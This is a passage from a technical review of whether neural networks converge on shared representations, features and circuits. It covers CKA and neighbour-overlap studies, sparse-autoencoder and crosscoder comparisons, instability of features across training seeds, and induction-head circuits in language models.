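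To test the explanation, Shi and colleagues measured how CKA changed with model size in four families of language models. In the table, 1 would mean that similarity to vision models always rises with size, and −1 that it always falls:

| Family | Best layer pair, uncalibrated | Best layer pair, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
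| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the score. It survived in Pythia, where the score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues chose a middle or final layer in advance, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA supplied only three model sizes each, which is too few to settle the question.

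How the vectors are prepared can matter as much as calibration. The 2024 experiment cut off extreme values before comparing networks. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step and only scaled the vectors to equal length, the trends for BLOOMZ at the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The reversal shows that premise 2 depends on a choice about data preparation, even for the measure that survives calibration. It doesn't show that larger models diverge, because without the cutoff a few huge numbers can dominate every distance.

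### Finding neighbours among millions of pictures

With only 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains only two cars, each can be the other's nearest neighbour in both a vision model and a language model because nothing else comes close. In a larger collection, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model. The two models' neighbours would then no longer match, even though both are reasonable.

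Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. They kept the original 1,024 pictures and captions as queries but searched for neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. Neighbour overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with *k* = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 with *k* = 1. Other pairs of vision and language models showed a similar decline when the collection grew to a million. The decline was also similar when an AI system rewrote the captions as descriptions of about 500 words, although the scores were higher throughout.

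The measure becomes stricter as the collection grows, so scores might fall for any two models. To check this, Koepke and colleagues also compared models of the same modality, or kind of data, as the collection grew to a million items. With *k* = 1, scores stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. Each pair shares a design and a training method, which favours high scores. But the score for DINOv2 and CLIP, whose training methods differ, also fell much less than the scores for the vision–language pairs.

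Koepke and colleagues found that they could keep the scores of vision and language models stable by letting *k* grow with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1%, or 10,000 neighbours in a collection of a million. They interpret this agreement as a match in broad categories. The original experiment had also looked at roughly the nearest 1%, ten out of 1,024, so the "local" neighbourhoods that survived calibration were coarse too. In the collection of a million, the trend with capability likewise vanished with *k* = 10 and returned with the nearest 1%.

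Shi and colleagues agree that a larger collection tests finer distinctions, and argue that this change of scale explains at least part of the collapse. In their experiment, they increased the collection from 256 to 16,384 pictures and kept *k* at 10. Each time the collection doubles, the overlap expected by chance halves. The typical overlap per doubling fell by about a third between vision and language models, by about 14% between vision models, and by less than 1% between language models that differed only in their random starting weights. When they used a fixed percentage of neighbours instead, scores were again nearly stable.

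The dispute is therefore mostly about what to call the result. An overlap of 0.008 among 15 million pictures is still thousands of times what chance would give, so agreement has not disappeared. Koepke and colleagues answer that identical representations would match at every level of detail, and that an overlap of about 1% shows only partial agreement, however unlikely it is by chance. The comparison within modalities supports their view, because a stricter test alone would not explain why agreement falls so much less for some pairs than for others.

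In another test, Koepke and colleagues show that neighbour overlap can fall without any loss of agreement. As they added more generated pictures for each caption, overlap with *k* = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012. The vision model's nearest neighbours were pictures with the same caption, while the language model's had to be different captions. CKA on the same data stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. They therefore treat the drop in overlap as a limitation of the measure, not as evidence that the models disagree.

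### Whether newer language models continue the trend

Premise 2 also implies a prediction about models released after the hypothesis was published. Koepke and colleagues tested it with 55 language models, from BLOOMZ to recent releases, on the original 1,024 pictures and captions. They fitted a straight line relating the 2024 models' scores on a benchmark to their neighbour overlap with DINOv2. They then checked how well the line predicted the overlap of newer models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the earlier ones, on at least one benchmark.

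On four tests covering science questions, school mathematics, general knowledge and logic, the line's *R*² for the newer models ranged from −1.75 to −0.58, which means that it did worse than predicting the newer models' average overlap for all of them. The newer models had become better at the tests without becoming correspondingly more similar to DINOv2. The result was the same when Koepke and colleagues left out models that had further training after the main phase, for instance to follow instructions, so such training does not seem to be the cause.

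The trend partly continued on two other benchmarks. *R*² was 0.30 on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and 0.49 on Wikitext, which measures how well a model predicts text. Both test skills close to what language models learn in their main phase of training, and many recent models already score near the top. Reasoning seems more relevant to a forecast about much stronger models, and the trend has levelled off there.

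The score might have levelled off because DINOv2, the vision model, captures only part of what a vision model could share with a strong language model. A better language model could not then raise the score further. The score levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2, which makes this explanation less likely, but all four belong to one family. Koepke and colleagues did not test what happens when both kinds of model improve together, which is the case premise 2 describes.

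### Agreement on relations and agreement on distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. A trend that appears in only one measure could therefore come from either difference.

To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores exact distances, so they compared the models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. In the previous section's example with inputs P, Q, R and S, both models' trees consist of the links P–Q, Q–R and R–S, although the lengths differ. The overlap of two trees is the share of links they have in common. After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision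 and language models had more tree overlap than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did.

Next, You and colleagues gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. Let *r* be the ratio of the two lengths after rescaling. The weight is

*w* = exp(−|log *r*| / *t*)

where a smaller *t* makes the test stricter. A difference of 10% in length gives a weight of 0.91 when *t* is 1, 0.39 when *t* is 0.1, and almost zero when *t* is 0.01. At these three settings, neighbour overlap kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and tree overlap kept 83%, 35% and 5.5%.

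Some loss is inevitable because every mismatch now lowers the score. More importantly, the rise with capability also flattened as the test became stricter, both locally and globally. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related and much less on the distances between them. The losses are about what one would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 10 to 20%, so the disagreement about distances is not extreme.

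Shi and colleagues question whether the tree captures much global structure. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, as with P–Q and R–S in the example. In the vision–language pairs they studied, these links made up about 88% of those the two trees shared, so tree overlap was largely another measure of nearest-neighbour agreement. The number of other shared links exceeded chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that such links became more common with model size.

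They attribute much of the conflict between the studies to differences in how strong the tests are. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Agreement on all distances is a stronger test than agreement on their order, which is stronger than agreement on neighbours or on trees. The same pair of models can therefore pass one study's test and fail another's.

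Shi and colleagues also checked whether vision and language models differ only by a distortion that preserves the order of distances. Across 136 model pairs, fitting the best increasing curve instead of a straight line explained only about 0.1% more of the difference between the two models' distances. The models therefore differ in which inputs they place closer together.

### Shared attributes as an explanation

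*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers an explanation of why networks might share neighbours but not distances. It starts from the idea that a network represents an input by adding up directions for the input's attributes:

*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ *zᵢ*(*x*) *mᵢ*(*x*) *aᵢ* + noise

Here *zᵢ*(*x*) is 1 if the input has attribute *i* and 0 if it doesn't, *aᵢ* is the direction for that attribute, and *mᵢ*(*x*) is the weight the network gives it. An input has the same attributes for every network, but the directions, weights and noise differ between networks.

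Suppose a husky and a wolf share the attributes "animal", "fur" and "four legs", and a truck has none of them. If the attribute directions are nearly at right angles, the inner product of two inputs is roughly a sum over the attributes they share. Any network with small enough noise will then place the husky closer to the wolf than to the truck, though how much closer depends on its weights. The paper proves a version of this for cases where inputs share clearly more or clearly fewer attributes. When two candidates share almost the same number, different weights can change which one is nearer. This would fit the finding that agreement is strong for broad categories and weak for fine distinctions.

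The paper tests the idea on 30 sets of representations from text, image and combined models. It uses sparse autoencoders to break each representation into a few active features and compares neighbours using those features. Neighbours usually overlapped more than they did with the original vectors, especially between modalities. Subtracting each model's average vector also raised agreement for all pairs, presumably because it removed something specific to that model.

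Noise should be larger for inputs that a network rarely saw in training. To check this, the paper compares how language models and text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors for tasks such as search, represent common English words. Agreement was higher for more frequent words, and the drop for rarer words was roughly proportional to one over the square root of frequency, as sampling error would be. If noise from scarce data lowers agreement, more training data should raise it, so premise 2 has some support from a mechanism as well as from a trend. The account also suggests that part of the rise in CKA with width is genuine, because wider networks can keep the directions for different attributes closer to right angles.

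The models in these tests had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading ones, and the paper acknowledges known faults of sparse autoencoders. Higher neighbour overlap also doesn't show that two models have the same individual features. In a stricter test that paired the features of two models as well as possible, the correlation was far higher than with shuffled inputs, but many features could still lack a counterpart.

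### Agreement within and across modalities

Language models agree closely with one another but agree with vision models mainly on broad structure. Koepke and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as dog breeds. The vision models received the photographs, and the language models received AI-written descriptions of them. To compare two models, they listed each model's distances between pairs of photographs and computed the rank correlation of the two lists, which is 1 if both lists rank the pairs in the same order.

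Six language models from different families correlated with one another at 0.94 to 0.98 even within single classes, where the differences between photographs are small. For vision models, the correlation over all photographs was about 0.95 within a family and 0.82 between DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58% of the agreement among vision models. Longer descriptions increased it, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

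To locate the agreement, Koepke and colleagues kept only the directions along which a model's representations vary most, then added the others back step by step. The correlation between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 with just three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. For two vision models or two language models, the equivalent drop was at most 0.02. Reproducing either model's full ordering of distances required the additional directions, so they were not noise, but the detail they added differed between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA.

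Vision and language models share more than broad categories. Within single classes, their agreement was 77 to 85% of the level among vision models, a smaller gap than for the ordering as a whole. Agreement also depends on the input. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) rotated the representations of four vision models to match one another as closely as possible, then ranked pictures by how much the models still differed. The vision models were up to twice as similar to language models on pictures where they agreed with one another as on pictures where they disagreed. An average over a whole collection can therefore hide the difference between inputs that many models represent alike and inputs that they don't.

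Comparisons within a modality have an advantage under any measure, because the language models all read exactly the same text, whereas a vision model sees a photograph and a language model reads an incomplete description of it. Longer descriptions eventually stopped helping, which suggests that missing information is not the whole explanation, but an AI captioning system wrote them all and may leave out the same things at any length. Language models also learn from much of the same text, which may account for some of their agreement.

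The evidence for premise 1, that capable networks represent things alike, is strong among current language models, for fine distinctions as well as broad ones. Between vision and language models, the evidence supports only a much weaker claim about broad structure. The evidence for premise 2, that networks become more alike as they become more capable, is less clear. Studies tested this trend mainly between modalities, where agreement is limited and the trend depends on the measure, the benchmark and how the data were prepared. Agreement is strong among language models, but the high scores don't show that it grew as the models improved. Correlations are already 0.94 to 0.98, so this measure has little room to rise.

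### Why broad agreement may not be enough to read a model

If two models agree only on broad categories, learning to read one is of limited help in reading the other. In the car example, both models group cars together, so a researcher could find the general concept of a car in each. But a direction that distinguishes cars by viewing angle in the vision model might have no counterpart in the language model. The distinctions that matter for safety are often this fine. A lie, an honest mistake and a line of dialogue in a story can all be false statements about the same subject, and two models that agree only on broad categories might not separate them in the same way.

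A high similarity score gives little protection against this. In the test with DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. Adding all the others lowered the rank correlation by 0.20 but CKA by only 0.01. Two models could therefore differ on nearly every fine distinction with almost no change in their CKA. Rare distinctions also have little effect on any average, because they affect too few inputs.

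A model can be readable even if it has low agreement with other models. Two models might both encode the make of a car and the viewing angle but emphasise them differently. An image's nearest neighbours would then differ between the models, even though a researcher could find both features in each. The higher overlap of sparse features is some evidence that this happens. Researchers can also study a vision model and a language model separately, each with its own tools, though this means doing the work twice. For predicting whether the next language model will resemble the current one, the close agreement among language models is better evidence than their weaker agreement with vision models. But even close agreement on distances doesn't establish whether the individual features recur.

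## Shared features across separately trained networks

Two models can match on distances but differ in their features, because a distance combines the effects of all the features, and many sets of features could produce the same distance. Carrying knowledge from one model to the next requires the features themselves to recur. *Feature universality* is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features.

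### From edge detectors to a general claim

Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks that they called speculative, the last of which was that separately trained networks learn similar features. This claim is least controversial for the first layer of vision models, where networks trained on natural images reliably learn to detect edges and stripes. For deeper layers, the team pointed to its curve detectors and to units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth patterns on the other. It found both in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, four image classifiers with different designs. Both also seemed to form in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet images.

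These are all low-level features. Detecting edges is close to the most efficient way to encode a small patch of an image, so very different networks would probably learn to do it. A detector for dog heads depends much more on the photographs a network was trained on and the categories it was trained to distinguish. Olah and colleagues left open whether the recurrence of low-level features was typical of features in general or an exception.

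They also warned that two different features can be mistaken for the same one because they respond to many of the same pictures, as a unit that detects fur and a unit that detects a dog's whole body do. To rule this out, researchers would have to establish what each unit detects in many models, and then check that the units are built from similar connections. Most later studies only measure how closely two units' responses match, which is easier to do for thousands of units but can't fully exclude such cases.

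### Matching neurons one by one

In the first systematic comparison, *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of an AlexNet-style classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. The team correlated every unit's responses to a large set of test images with those of the units in the same layer of another copy. A correlation of 1 means two units' responses rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no such relationship. In the first layer, some units had a nearly perfect counterpart, but for others the best match had a correlation of only about 0.3.

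Some units may have lacked a partner because the networks divided the same work differently. One network might represent faces with six units and another with five, leaving one without a match. Li and colleagues found signs of this in small groups of units, which often covered the same subspace in different networks even though the individual units differed. This means that mixtures of the units in one network's group could produce the same vectors as mixtures of those in the other's.

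Networks with different tasks also share some units. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared eight vision models, including classifiers, models trained without labels and models that generate images. The study ran the same generated images through pairs of models and kept two units only if each was among the other's five closest matches. It typically found about 50 shared concepts, which is few for models with thousands of units. These included heads, hands, shirts, contours and shading. The study also used the matches to generate a cat in the same pose as a dog, by adjusting a cat generator until its units responded like the matching units of a model given an image of the dog.

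In language models, the share of matching neurons is small even under favourable conditions. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, through the models and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the others. Because a neuron's best match among thousands will be fairly high by chance, they subtracted a baseline:

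excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures of neurons)

Because the random mixtures contain the same information as the neurons, a high excess means that the individual neuron recurs, not just the information it helps carry. In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, which is also a small language model, and about 4% in the smallest GPT-2.

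Most of these universal neurons had a clear interpretation. Some responded to words beginning with a particular letter, one to medical text, and one to a comma just before the current word. Another lowered the probability that the model would predict a number between 1700 and 2050, a range that includes most years mentioned in ordinary text.

Universal neurons matter more than their number suggests. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that these neurons appeared early and that over 80% of them remained universal at later stages. Removing them clearly worsened the models' predictions.

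*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, covering language models with up to 30 billion parameters from four families and vision models with up to 5 billion. Dravid and colleagues counted a pair of neurons as shared if each was the other's best match, so their counts aren't comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as *N*^α, where *N* is the total number of neurons, with α between 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction is about 60% lower. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, so the matching procedure alone doesn't explain the growth.

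Shared neurons can be very precise. Dravid and colleagues tested a neuron in a Pythia model that responded to JavaScript and had a match in a model from another family. When they used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages, it scored 0.98 on a measure where 1 means no errors and no omissions. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no match scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection. This was a single hand-picked case, but it suggests that unmatched neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several things at once.

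### More features than neurons

Superposition, in which most neurons take part in several features, could explain why so few neurons match even if the features do. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

| Features present | Representation | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
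| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each reading is the inner product of the representation with that feature's direction. If the next layer discards negative readings, it reads A correctly when A is alone. When A and B occur together, both appear at half strength, and when all three occur, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. Layers with thousands of neurons have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

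Olah and colleagues observed something like this in InceptionV1. In the layer after its car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, later layers can still tell them apart without a dedicated car neuron.

Another network could have the same features for cars and dogs but combine cars with boats in a neuron instead. The mixed neurons in the two networks would then not match, even though the features would. Dravid and colleagues turn this idea into a simple model of their results. They assume that a feature's importance falls with its rank *r* as *r*^−β, where β is greater than 1, and that a network has a limited capacity for keeping features separate. The best use of that capacity is to give the most important features neurons that represent almost nothing else and leave the rest mixed.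 The number of cleanly separated features then grows as *N*^(1/β), more slowly than the number of neurons. The measured exponents would correspond to a β of about 1.4 to 2. The model fits the trend, but many of its unmatched features could be either common to all networks or specific to one, and researchers have to undo the mixing to find out which.

### How a sparse autoencoder undoes the mixing

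Given a representation *h*, a sparse autoencoder computes a strength *zᵢ* for each feature in its dictionary and rebuilds *h* from the features' directions *dᵢ*:

*z* = σ(*Wh* + *c*)

*ĥ* = *b* + Σᵢ *zᵢdᵢ*

Here *W*, *c*, *b* and the directions are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and σ sets weak or negative strengths to zero. Training minimises

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α Σᵢ *zᵢ*

The squared term measures how far the reconstruction is from *h*. The other term, an L1 penalty, increases the loss for every active feature, and α sets its strength. Without a limit on active features, the autoencoder could reconstruct *h* perfectly from meaningless directions. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features, for example 64 out of 16,384.

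The loss used to train these dictionaries does not measure meaning. The method assumes that a model's real features are sparse, so that the lowest-loss description of a representation is also the one the model uses. An error in that assumption would affect every comparison made with them.

### Matching dictionaries from different models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used such dictionaries to compare models of different sizes and generations. They didn't expect two models to have identical features, but tested whether corresponding features have similar relations to one another. If "January" lies near "February" in one model's dictionary, the matching features should lie near each other in the other's. The procedure was as follows:

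1. Run the same text through both models and pair each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose activity correlates with it most.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, pairs whose strongest examples have no keyword in common, and cases where several features have the same partner.
3. Compare how the remaining features' directions are arranged in the two models.

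For the last step they used a score called SVCCA, which finds the mixtures of directions that correlate best between two models and averages those correlations. Between middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two of Google's open models, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same features. Some groups of related features also matched. In two Pythia models, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings. Features for countries in two Gemma models did not score reliably above chance.

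A score based on the distances between features was much lower, at 0.195 for the same Gemma pair, though still far above chance. Whole representations show a similar pattern, with models matching more closely on which things are related than on the exact distances between them.

Only about 10 to 30% of pairs remained after filtering, and 7% in a comparison of two Llama models, so the high scores describe a minority of features that the team had already selected for having a plausible partner. The main comparisons were also all between models from the same developer. They show that related models share a core of features, but they do not show that most features belong to it.

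A crosscoder avoids matching two dictionaries after the fact. It is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models at once. It reads both models' representations of the same text and computes a single set of strengths *zᵢ*, but gives each feature two directions, *aᵢ* for model A and *bᵢ* for model B. It then has to rebuild both representations:

loss = ‖*h*ᴬ − *ĥ*ᴬ‖² + ‖*h*ᴮ − *ĥ*ᴮ‖² + α Σᵢ *zᵢ*(‖*aᵢ*‖ + ‖*bᵢ*‖)

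If both directions of a feature have a substantial length, both models use it. If the length of *bᵢ* is close to zero, the feature appears to belong to model A alone. A list of such differences would be valuable for checking a new model, because researchers could start with the features its predecessor lacks. But shortening a direction that contributes little also lowers the crosscoder's penalty. A feature that model B uses weakly can then seem absent from B, so researchers need to check apparent differences in the models themselves.

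Features can also recur within one model, across languages. In 2025, Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found that the same features for smallness and for opposites became active each time. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. One would expect this difference if larger models represent the subject of a text more than its wording. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and sharing features between languages within one model is different from sharing them between models.

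Text length complicates the measurement of shared features. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, noticed that English and French versions of a text share more active features the longer the text is. This could have been an artefact, for instance of features that track position in the text, so they compared single sentences from translated paragraphs. The last sentences shared more features than the first ones, whereas the opposite was true for unrelated English and French sentences. They conclude, as a preliminary result, that the model probably builds up a richer understanding as it reads.

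### Different dictionaries for the same model

All these comparisons assume that a dictionary reflects the model it came from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights.

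Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one to maximize the average cosine of the angle between paired directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine with its partner was at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 45 degrees, for both the direction that detects the feature and the one that writes it back. Only 42% of features met this threshold. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 30% did.

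Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features made sense to a human reader. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its forced partner in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. A researcher who trains one autoencoder will therefore miss features that another run would have found.

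Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's representation, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. A larger dictionary may also replace a general feature with several specific ones. They describe how a feature for words beginning with L can fail to activate on "lion" because a separate feature for that word activates instead. Anyone who relied on the general feature to find all such words would miss some.

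Both autoencoders were applied to the same model, so these differences can't come from a change in the model, and in that sense they count against the tool. The autoencoders may differ because the model has a definite set of features and each autoencoder finds only part of it, or because some parts of the model's representation have no single correct set of directions. Similarly, a position on a map can be described by its distances north and east or equally well by its distances along two diagonals, and neither description is more correct.

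Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that the map comparison applies to many unstable features. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Their test was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only the directions the autoencoders use to write features back, and their dictionaries were smaller. Both choices would tend to raise agreement.

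The unstable features together occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and those from one run covered nearly the same subspace as those from another. To test whether crowding alone could make features unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features. Eighty had directions of their own in a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 were packed into a plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the packed features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though they were just as real. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that crowding explains every unstable feature. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers in 2015, when groups of units matched across networks but single units didn't.

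They also compared several training methods on the same layer. In the table, "variation explained" is the share of variation in the representations that the autoencoder reproduces:

| Method | Average active features | Variation explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 9.8% | 52% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 88% | 2.8% | 72% |
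| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 3.4% | 62% |

Every row uses the same model, so the large differences in stability come from the method. The L1 penalty gives the most repeatable dictionary but leaves more of the representation unexplained, so agreement between runs is not enough to show that a dictionary is complete. Longer training does not eliminate the instability, since about 8% of features were still unstable with TopK after 10 billion tokens.

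Unstable features seem to contribute less to the model's predictions. When Gerasimov and colleagues deleted some of them from the rebuilt representation, the predictions barely got worse, even though they deleted four times as many features as in a comparable test with stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments much more often, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases and grammar. These results are reassuring for explaining a model's ordinary behaviour but less so for safety, because a feature that is active only when a model considers deceiving someone would hardly affect the average error that the deletion test measured.

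The seed results make both high and low matching scores harder to interpret as evidence about convergence. If two dictionaries of the same model share only 30 to 42% of their features, a similar figure for two different models would not show that the models differ. Researchers also need to measure agreement between several dictionaries of each model, and treat that as the highest score they could expect between models. Shared starting weights can also create false agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that one collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models used the same random seed throughout, which may have inflated earlier reports of matches between neighbouring layers.

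### Equal outputs from disordered networks

A network may have no tidy features for even a perfect tool to find. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that good performance can hide such disorder. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture by computing the colour at every position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The team then trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures.

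The networks produced almost identical images but were organised differently inside. In the Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth while leaving the rest of the face intact. Changing single weights in the trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network computes what should be one thing, such as the symmetry between two halves of a face, in separate pieces. It is entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another.

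This shows that two networks can produce the same output for every input while using different features, so equal performance is not evidence that features are universal. It could also limit what researchers can learn from a feature dictionary. A language model might have several separate mechanisms for judging whether a statement is true, each active on different topics. Researchers who found one of them could mistake it for the model's general concept of truth and wrongly expect it to work on new topics.

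Whether large models are organised like this remains uncertain. A network that draws one picture gains nothing from reusing a component elsewhere, but a language model has to handle many subjects with limited capacity. This should favour general components, in line with Huh and colleagues' multitask scaling hypothesis. The precise JavaScript neuron and the features shared between languages also suggest that large models are not fractured throughout. However, Kumar and colleagues object that such examples of order in particular places reveal little about the rest of the network.

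### Which features people notice

Evidence for shared features tends to come from the features that are easiest to recognise. Suppose a model has 1,000 features and people can recognise 200 of them. If 160 of those 200 recur in another model, along with 80 of the other 800, then 24% of all the features recur, but researchers who look only for features they recognise will report 80%.

The early evidence from vision models is open to this objection. Curves are easy to spot in a picture, and neuroscientists already expected visual systems to detect them. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars is harder to describe, and even harder to search for in another network. Lan and colleagues introduced a similar bias when they required matched features to have a keyword in common. This was sensible, because poor pairings would have obscured real similarity, but it favours features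 that correspond to familiar words.

Gurnee and colleagues largely avoided the problem by selecting neurons by correlation alone. Only afterwards did they find that most of these neurons were interpretable. This is better evidence that sharing and readability go together, but it applies to individual neurons, and superposition makes a neuron hard to match across models for the same reason that it makes the neuron hard to read. The test would miss a concept that both models spread over many neurons, whether or not the concept was familiar to people.

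Recognising a feature is also weaker evidence than it seems that the feature is meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. An AI system could still describe many of the resulting features accurately enough to predict when they would be active. Many of the trained model's features reappeared across autoencoder training runs, while most of the random model's did not. Repeating the training therefore helps identify features that only look meaningful, but it can't show what a stable feature means if nobody recognises it.

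## Shared circuits across seeds, sizes and architectures

Two networks can have the same features and still behave differently, because the features may be connected differently. Suppose two coding assistants both have a feature for a bug in the user's program and another for a user who sounds confident. In the first assistant, the bug feature alone makes the model mention the bug. In the second, the confidence feature suppresses that response. A researcher who had studied only the first assistant might recognise both features in the second, but would wrongly expect it to tell confident users about their bugs. To predict its behaviour, the researcher also needs to know its circuit, the way those features are connected. How far an explanation of one model's behaviour applies to another therefore depends on whether the models share circuits as well as features.

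### Induction heads

The best-known recurring circuit continues repeated sequences. It occurs in transformers, the design behind most current language models, which process text as a row of tokens. A transformer's *attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose a story mentions "Ada Quill" and, some pages later, "Ada" again. If each name is one token, the circuit predicts "Quill" in three steps:

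1. At the first "Quill", a previous-token head copies information from the token just before it. The representation of "Quill" now also contains the fact that "Ada" came before.
2. At the second "Ada", an induction head compares the current token with these records and gives most weight to the token that followed "Ada" last time.
3. The induction head copies "Quill" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

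The circuit works on random tokens as well as names, so a model can use it to continue patterns that never occurred in its training data. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that induction heads formed in most of the models studied soon after 2 billion tokens of training, regardless of model size. An earlier study had found that they formed between 2 and 5 billion tokens.

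### The same algorithm with different components

Tigges and colleagues tracked several circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". To find the circuit, they scored each connection in the model by estimating how much performance would drop if that connection carried information from an altered sentence in which Mary gives the drink. They kept the smallest set of high-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. Such circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's connections.

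During training, heads in these circuits often became weaker at a particular job or stopped doing it, and other heads took over. The overall algorithm stayed the same. It was also similar in models of very different sizes, although larger models used more components. A description of the algorithm's steps therefore remains correct as training continues, even if a list of the important heads goes out of date.

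Some details of the steps differed between model families. Copy suppression heads lower the probability of words that have already appeared. In GPT-2, where researchers first described this circuit, these heads make the answer worse by suppressing the correct name, while in Pythia they improve it by suppressing the wrong one. All four of the team's tasks were simple enough for small models, so the results may not hold for more complex behaviour.

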